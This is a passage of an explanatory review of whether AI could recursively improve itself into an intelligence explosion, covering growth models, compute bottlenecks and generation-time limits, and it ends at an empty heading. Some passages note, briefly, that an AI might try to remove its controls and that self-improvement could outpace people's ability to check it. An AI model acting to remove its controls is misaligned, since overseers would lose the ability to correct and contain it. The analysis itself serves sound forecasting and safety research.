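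The collapse experiments are convincing evidence that models degrade when they learn from whatever they generate. An independent check helps by adding information about which attempts worked. STaR keeps only the solutions that reach the right answer. AlphaZero trained only on its own games and improved enormously, since the rules of chess determined who had won. In AI research, the outside signal comes from experiments. When an agent edits a training procedure and runs it, the result depends on how neural networks behave, which the agent didn't know beforehand. Selection can still narrow the range of ideas, so the loop needs a way to maintain variety, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of mediocre agents. Experiments also take time and compute, so an AI that depends on them can't improve faster than it can run them.

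*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reported that, as of November 2025, no system had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement, and that every attempt had levelled off after a cycle or two. A year later, Conitzer thought it unclear whether an AI could create a significantly more capable successor on its own. He suggested that scale matters so much in language models that a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train a larger and more powerful model than itself. AI systems have already built more capable successors with people doing part of the work, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. The arguments that an AI cannot build a better one all fail, and how much help it needs is an empirical question.

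### Whether the gains keep coming

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that self-improvement would then quickly make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

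Thorstad argues that claims like these need extraordinary evidence, and that extrapolating a curve doesn't provide it. A 1960 model of world population implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026. Instead growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s the United States approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

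The semiconductor case is awkward for Thorstad, however, because the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling throughout that period. Companies put in enough extra labour and money to make up for ideas getting harder to find. They had to get those inputs from elsewhere in the economy, whereas in a self-improving loop the better system supplies more research itself. Such a loop can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of ability requires 50% more research than the one before, and also doubles the amount of research the systems do per month. Then each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and progress speeds up. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the one before, it takes 50% longer than the last, and progress slows down. Thorstad notes that many arguments for the singularity rely on models that already include diminishing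 returns.

He also argues that any stage nobody can speed up, such as building a chip factory, may hold back the rest, though how much can only be estimated. He adds that hardware is nearing its physical limits, with transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Yampolskiy notes that the speed of light and quantum noise set ultimate limits on computation, but agrees that supercomputers are nowhere near running out of matter. Growth has to stop somewhere, but unless it stops near the human level, the limit offers little reassurance to people who hope to oversee the process.

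Thorstad's most direct challenge to proportionality is a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which few people would accept.

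But whether a gain is linear depends on the units. In chess's Elo rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly by rating and exponentially by its odds of winning. The problem of scale that Chalmers conceded therefore affects his critic too. A similar problem affects El Louadi's comparison of rising AI research spending ($52 billion in 2020, a projected $250 billion in 2025) with shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but no model can score above 100 per cent, so the gain was bound to shrink as models improved.

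The positive evidence for proportionality is also thin. Chalmers observes that a relatively small difference in design ability, between Alan Turing and an average person, was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the very start of the field, when none of the easy discoveries had been made, and that the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small. It's also far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so the example doesn't show a machine going on to design a better one. Thorstad seems right. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected his whole case might depend on it.

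The sequence could also go wrong without anyone noticing. Bugs too minor to affect performance are hard to detect, and Yampolskiy worries that they could build up over the generations, as mutations do, until a system misjudges its successors or stops working. More intelligent systems might be better at finding such bugs, but a bug in the evaluation is harder to catch, because the evaluation is used to find bugs.

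### One laboratory or a whole economy

In a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI systems could improve themselves. Hanson doubts what he calls a local intelligence explosion, which he describes in *The Age of Em* (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). In this scenario, a small team with one AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in the system's design. That innovation quickly leads to several more, until the AI is more effective at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined.

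In Hanson's view, progress comes from many small contributions across the economy. Yudkowsky (2013) sets out a version of this view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it was fair. On this account, no single agent is responsible for more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and that remains true after AIs become as capable as people. AIs do a small share of the world's mental work at first and a larger share as they get cheaper, so growth rises gradually. Hanson still expected change to become fast, with the world economy eventually doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. He disagrees with Yudkowsky more about where the improvement happens than about its speed.

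Events so far partly support Hanson. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, so it can't be done with tiny resources, and labs draw on decades of other people's research. But a handful of companies train the strongest models. If one of them could run millions of AI researchers on its own chips, as in Davidson's illustration, it might account for much more than a tiny fraction of progress, and the economy-wide view would then fit the future less well than it fits the past.

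Yudkowsky thinks the central issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves when it puts its gains back into larger models, faster hardware or better algorithms. He introduces the idea with the first self-sustaining man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Such a reaction grows when k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies away when k is below 1. Enrico Fermi's team brought k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

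Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium would start the reaction in his pile, and he withdrew the control rod a few inches at a time. Nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for AI. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the pile as an argument by analogy, and he notes that an AI, unlike uranium, might try to remove its controls.

He then describes what would happen at different values of k. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose, for example, that w units of work improve the system by only log(w), and the system adds that gain to its original effort. With natural logarithms and a starting effort of 1,000 units, the first improvement is 6.908, and the second and third are both about 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, growth is steady, as Hanson expects. If k is far above 1, a system that can reinvest without waiting for new factories improves explosively. Forethought's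 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a related case, in which software progress alone keeps the loop going on a fixed stock of hardware.

Yudkowsky favours the high figure, for two reasons. The evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to improve. And people have never been able to use the progress they have made since the invention of farming to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could.

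The evolutionary evidence is weak. It comes from one lineage, Yudkowsky calls his own summary "incredibly oversimplified", and engineers may struggle with changes that natural selection made easily. His point about reinvestment is much stronger. In Thorstad's examples of drugs and crops, no discovery made the researchers more intelligent, so returns could well be higher in AI research, though they could still be below 1.

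### Secure premises and measurable ones

The claim that a system can help to build a better one is about as secure as any in this subject. Nobody has found a principle of information or computation that forbids it, and extendible methods are in daily use. The proportionality thesis is not well established. Chalmers states it for all systems and all increases, which is more than anyone could show, but he points out that his argument only needs it to hold for one kind of system over a limited number of generations. Thorstad's objections to growth over many orders of magnitude lose some of their force against this weaker version, because AI could get well beyond people's ability to check it long before it was a thousand times more intelligent than they are.

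Labs could also test the modest form. They could give an older and a newer model the same compute and time, and compare how much each improves a training method. They could then measure how much more research the next gain of the same size requires. If research output rises faster than the difficulty over several generations, progress accelerates; otherwise it fades. Tests in other fields would show whether gains in AI research carry over to abilities that matter outside the lab. Researchers could also estimate how much of the work has an easy and trustworthy check, since without one a self-improvement loop can't reliably separate improvements from mistakes.

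## How strong the feedback from one generation to the next must be

Economists have studied for decades whether research can keep up as ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues adapt these economists' tools to AI, starting from a model of research without AI.

### From Jones's equation to a feedback loop

The economist Charles Jones published that model in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the number of researchers. Then, leaving out a constant for the units:

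rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, the rate less than doubles because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0, a fixed staff could keep A growing exponentially. With β at 1, the same staff would add a fixed amount to A each year, so the percentage gain would shrink.

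These exponents are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. With a fixed staff, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency changes the rate of improvement by 1−β per cent, and growth speeds up only if 1−β is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

AI adds another path. Better algorithms, together with training compute, produce a more capable model, and a more capable model helps people find better algorithms. The strength of this path is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency makes a model 0.5 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 per cent. The path then contributes 0.4. If the direct effect, 1−β, is 0.5, the total is 0.9. This total is the feedback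 strength, E:

E = direct effect of A + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on the rate of improvement)

If E stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^E. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(E−1). As A increases, the growth rate falls if E is below 1, stays the same if E equals 1, and rises if E is above 1. The times in this table assume that A starts by tripling each year, roughly its recent pace.

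| E | Growth rate after A rises tenfold | Time for the first tenfold rise | Time for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 of the original | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 1 | unchanged | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times the original | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

If E is below 1, progress continues but slows down. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential, but E is unlikely to stay at that value. If E is above 1, acceleration sustains itself. If E stayed at 1.2, the formula would give infinite efficiency after about four and a half years. Ord shows that growth can't approach such a limit unless the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. In practice, E has to fall before growth reaches the limit.

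### The 15 per cent threshold

Nobody can observe E directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors for which some data exist. They assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute combine into a single quantity of research effort. Acceleration then sustains itself if

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

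This product isn't E, but it passes 1 at the same point, provided that the direct effect alone is below 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have lab staff and experimental compute, so they set the return to research at 1. Judging by how ECI scores have risen with training compute, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. Without outside growth in staff or compute, keeping up that pace would require those 7 points to triple research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

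They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a gain of 9 per cent per point raises productivity about fourfold, while 15 per cent would have raised it about ninefold.

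The fourfold figure is the engineers' own impression, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Even if engineers finish tasks four times as fast, they don't produce four times as much research, because experiments also need compute. The engineers' survey appeared with Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points come from a different model. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points.

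The threshold is no more certain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress in leading models range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. So whether labs fall below the threshold depends on which published estimate is used. In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the least certain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

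Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which were too weak to help at all. An average over 16 points can hide a trend like this. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been about 19 per cent for each of them, above the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it relies on the same calibration, so its conclusion isn't independent support.

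### If AI did all the research

This calibration describes labs where people still do much of the work. In their report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all of it while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Progress would jump because a lab could run many copies of the AI. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how fast software improves compared with the research effort behind it.

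Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long efficiency takes to double. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months in image recognition, 4 months in Go and 8 months in language models. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins contributed. They settled on a doubling time of six months for language models. Research effort has probably grown more slowly, so they conclude that software alone could plausibly keep progress accelerating. Their figures leave out entirely new abilities, which they think may matter more than efficiency. But a survey of algorithms in general found that close to half of the types had barely improved over several decades.

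Later work expresses this comparison as r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. In Jones's equation, r is λ divided by β. If AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to A, so A^λ replaces L^λ and the exponents on A add up to 1 + λ − β. This sum, E, is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Only for language models was the 90 per cent range entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues illustrate what could follow using the averages of these estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give an E of 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a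 year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Most models cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, which is still fast. The estimate of r also comes from poor data. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort partly by the number of published papers, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which owe a lot to computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew rapidly over the same period. Some of the gains attributed to algorithms may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

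Jones's model also puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. In it, an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress almost at once, even though experiments take time to finish. Economists developed the model for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, so its results for a millionfold increase in researchers deserve little trust.

### The dispute over compute

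A shortage of chips for testing ideas may prevent a software-only explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily labour can replace research compute, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. When it is below 1, untested ideas pile up, and extra researchers eventually contribute almost nothing to progress.

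One estimate of σ is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute and labor are good substitutes, the labs should have used a lot more compute per employee, and they did. The estimate was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible as long as r is above 1.

But researchers may need to run experiments close to the size of the largest models, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at about −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour can't replace experiments at all, and an explosion would require a β below 0. Discoveries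 would then have to make later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data can't show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That implies the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The higher estimate isn't very stable either, since it fell to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

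Ho and Whitfill also consider the intermediate case where σ is exactly 1, in which compute slows progress without stopping it. In this case, r shrinks by compute's share of research spending, which they put at about two thirds. This cuts each of their estimates to about a third, so 1.9 becomes about 0.6 and none is above 1. If σ is 1 and they are right about the share, software alone wouldn't be enough.

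The best reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, σ no longer matters, and an explosion again requires only that r be above 1. Whitfill and Wu answer that labs also use the more efficient algorithms in their largest training runs. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of those runs, efficiency doesn't increase the number a lab can run. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether small experiments show what will work in large models, and whether AI could get better at predicting large-model results from small experiments.

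Even a firm compute limit would leave room for a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, or roughly a year's progress every 12 days. He and others doubt that σ can be very low for raw compute, since compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without becoming a hard limit. That argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments.

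Ho and Whitfill propose testing directly how much AI research depends on compute. A lab could randomly give some researchers more compute than others and measure how much more they discover, or check how many ideas that worked in small models still work in large ones. Until a lab publishes such results, the need for compute remains the most serious objection to a software-only explosion, though not a decisive one.

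### Human judgement, training compute and data

Many models of automated research treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the lab spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

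How much the remaining human tasks matter depends on whether more work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, such as deciding which research direction to pursue. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, unlimited AI labour makes research at most ten times as fast. In Tadepalli's main calculation, where tasks substitute moderately well, the limit is over 360 times as fast. Nobody has measured how well tasks substitute in AI research, so we can learn little from the model about how long the need for human judgement would slow research down.

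Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion. He based the capability estimate on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete and an assumption about how the lengths of research tasks are distributed. In 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, both returns were above 1. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the inputs only span the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the runs, and estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't help settle that dispute.

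Limited training compute could also weaken the feedback by making better algorithms less useful. Cunningham and colleagues report research by Gundlach and colleagues showing that many past algorithmic advances helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute T multiplied by either T or algorithmic quality A, whichever is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further does nothing until the lab gets more chips. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have ever more compute. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that don't need more compute.

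Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Training on answers that a program can check gets around this shortage in mathematics, programming and some AI research, but in biology the feedback is slower and more expensive.

There is some direct evidence that current AI runs into diminishing returns quickly. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that buying more AI labour of today's quality doesn't do much.

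### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

AI progress could accelerate only in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which adds to economic output. Only narrow capability enters E. Broad capability also accelerates if enough of each algorithmic gain carries over to other work, but the share that carries over could fall. For example, a lab might have superhuman systems for optimising code while AI made slow progress in fields where it can't easily check its answers. Narrow progress might later spread if, say, such a system discovered a way for models to learn from far less data.

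AI may also be much better at some parts of AI research than at others, which could produce a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that ends when the unimproved parts limit further progress. Suppose two stages of training each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Further work on that stage gains almost nothing until AI can improve the other one. Some improvements also have low limits. If a routine already uses half of a chip's computing capacity, its speed can at most double.

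E can therefore be above 1 for a while and then fall below it, so a few months of rapid acceleration wouldn't show that an unlimited explosion had begun.

### Chips and the wider economy

If software alone isn't enough, AI could also improve the hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. They expect AI to automate them in that order, since software research is entirely digital while chip production requires capable robots. Their figures are rough, and the odds leave out regulation and conflict. The last column shows how much effective compute could increase before reaching physical limits.

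| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds that this loop alone accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | all research at AI labs | about three months to train a new model | 50 per cent | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | research and design at chip companies | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65 per cent | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | building and running chip factories | years to build a factory | 80 per cent | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

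The odds rise to about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and to 90 per cent for all three loops. The odds are good for chip technology because each doubling of hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. That research included spending on equipment as well as labour, so AI researchers alone would achieve less. The odds are even better for chip production because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design pushes the return above 1.

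Money provides another feedback loop. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens within individual companies, even though AI has had little measurable effect on the economy as a whole. With such loops, acceleration can sustain itself even if software feedback alone is too weak. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at only 13 per cent of tasks automated. But that figure assumes the tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. If they do, extra AI workers become less and less valuable and growth slows, unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to compensate.

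Davidson and colleagues find several scenarios plausible. In a rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. In a bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold in a surge and then slows, and hardware drives later acceleration. In a gradual one, the feedback from software and chip design is too weak to accelerate progress, so AI improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until robots can build factories. People would then have years of warning, much of it from seeing the factories under construction.

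## How long each generation takes

The growth formulas for the feedback loop treat progress as continuous, so that at every instant a slightly better AI is already doing slightly faster research. In a real lab, a better training method doesn't speed up research until somebody has trained a model with it and put that model to work. Ord calls the time one cycle of this loop takes the generation time. He argues that whether growth can truly explode depends more on the generation time than on the size of the gains.

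On the averages that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months. But the third doubling would take only 2.6 months and the tenth about 12 days, while a large training run can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note. The continuous picture fails here because it requires the gains to speed up research before anyone could train a model that contained them.

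### Growth in rounds

Ord's alternative uses A_n, the system's ability after n rounds of improvement, and T_n, the time the nth round takes. Ability stays level during a round and jumps at the end, so its graph is a staircase. All feedback has some such delay. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. Steps that short hardly matter, so a continuous equation describes the squeal well enough, but AI rounds can last months or years.

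A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is a date by which a quantity passes every finite level. It can't happen if every generation takes the same amount of time. If each takes three months, for example, ten years contain 40 generations. Ability starts at a finite level and each generation adds a finite amount, so it is still finite after ten years. This is true however large the gains are. If ability starts at 10 and each generation squares it, it reaches 10^16 after a year and a number with about 1.1 trillion digits after ten years, which is still finite. The same reasoning applies if generations vary in length but never get shorter than some minimum, since only finitely many of them fit before any date.

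Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Growth reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these hold:

- the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains in ability add up to infinity.

If the times have a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish before some date. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter stages. If the condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Infinitely many rounds take ability past every level if the gains have no finite total. If the gains do have a finite total, even infinitely many rounds can't raise ability by more than that total.

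Two of Ord's examples show that far exceeding one condition doesn't make up for missing the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after four rounds, a little over two years in, it is a 620-digit number. There is still no singularity, because the round times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total. In the second, the nth round is barely shorter, at 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to ability. After a million rounds and about 13 years, ability has risen by 14 units. Yet the round times add up to just under 101 years, and ability passes every finite level before then.

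Progress can speed up because each generation brings a larger improvement or because each generation takes less time. Only shorter generations can produce a singularity. Doubling times, which researchers often use to describe AI progress, are therefore misleading. In the example where ability squares every three months, the average doubling time falls from 27 days in the first round to 14 in the second and 7 in the third, and it continues toward zero. A plot of doubling times alone would seem to show an approaching singularity, even though each generation still takes three months.

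### Solomonoff's series and a two-month floor

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Ray Solomonoff, 1985) presents one of the earliest models with a singularity. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years if the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and proportionally faster if the community grows. People then start to buy machines that can do computer science. These machines make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more of them. If the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget, they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years.

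Solomonoff thought growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years was very likely. He didn't believe growth would become infinite, because an infinity in science, he wrote, usually means the equations stop being valid as that point approaches.

The version people usually repeat is simpler, and Chalmers quotes it from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of research, as the researchers experience time. Once AI systems do that research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so each round takes half as much calendar time as the one before. The rounds last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. Each round uses up half the time left before the end of year 4. Infinitely many rounds therefore fit into four years, and each one doubles the speed, so both of Ord's conditions hold.

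Now suppose no round can take less than two months. The first four rounds still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. The fifth would have taken six weeks but now takes two months, as does every round after it.

| Months since the start | Speed with no floor | Speed with a two-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 36 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 42 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 45 | 16 times | 16 times |
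| 48 | infinite | 32 times |
| 57 | – | 1,024 times |
| 69 | – | 65,536 times |

The two histories are identical for almost four years. Then speed goes to infinity in the one without the floor, while the one with the floor settles into exponential growth of six doublings, or 64-fold, a year. That is still far faster than the growth of about 1.4-fold a year before AI took over the research.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. He treated computing power as a function of the world's knowledge, which computers in turn increase. Growth is exponential if power rises in direct proportion to knowledge, but reaches a singularity if power rises with the square of knowledge because computers become both faster and more numerous. He was surprised that such modest feedback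 was enough.

If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on times as long as the first round, and their total length grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, they last 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total is about 1.64 times the length of the first round. A two-year first round would then lead to a singularity after about 3.3 years, even though the speed-up from each generation to the next keeps shrinking.

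Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, also found growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date. If the rate of improvement is x(1 + log x) rather than x, then x grows as an exponential of an exponential. Squaring the logarithmic factor produces a singularity, with x becoming infinite at a finite date. In continuous equations, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is very narrow, since a rate equal to any fixed power of x above 1 produces a singularity. Ord shows that when improvement comes in rounds with a minimum length, all growth faster than exponential stays finite at every date.

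### What sets the floor

The minimum length of a round of improvement depends on what the AI is improving. An agent can rewrite its harness and start using the new version in seconds. A new pretraining method requires a training run that takes months. Better chips require changes in factories, and Ord estimates that it would take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips.

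Ord thinks the fastest loop, in which a fixed model keeps redesigning its own harness, would soon stop producing gains because the model would run out of useful changes. This would happen even though an AI could repeat that loop millions of times in the time a training run takes. Further gains require changing the model, so the longer loop then determines the speed of progress.

Epoch AI found that pretraining runs for leading language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers would reach that limit around 2027 if the trend continued. So far, labs have generally used algorithmic gains to make models better rather than to finish them sooner.

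Labs could use efficiency gains to shorten training. In the Forethought research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson points out that if training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train an equally capable model with half the compute and, if enough of the work can run in parallel, in half the time. He roughly estimates that software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

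That small delay depends on labs shortening their runs gradually, well before AI takes over all the research. Davidson also built a simple model in which runs still take 100 days at the moment of full automation and software is already improving ten times as fast as in 2025. With one set of inputs, an explosion that would take 5 months without retraining takes 16 months with it, or 10 months if the first run lasts 30 days. He concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs get much shorter beforehand or improvements that don't require retraining are large. He has limited confidence in these figures.

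Davidson's model still reaches infinity because it lets training get faster forever. In practice, training can only get so fast, because each batch of data adjusts the weights that the next batch starts from. A lab can use more chips to process a batch faster, but it can't process all the batches at once. Experiments take time too, and Liu and colleagues warn that validating each new system may become more expensive as systems improve. Nobody has published a good estimate of the shortest time a generation could take. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training would hold progress back, or on how far labs could get by repeatedly improving one model through post-training. A minimum of one week would allow 52 generations a year, while a minimum of three months would allow only four, so not knowing the minimum greatly limits what anyone can predict about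 takeoff.

### Phases and ceilings

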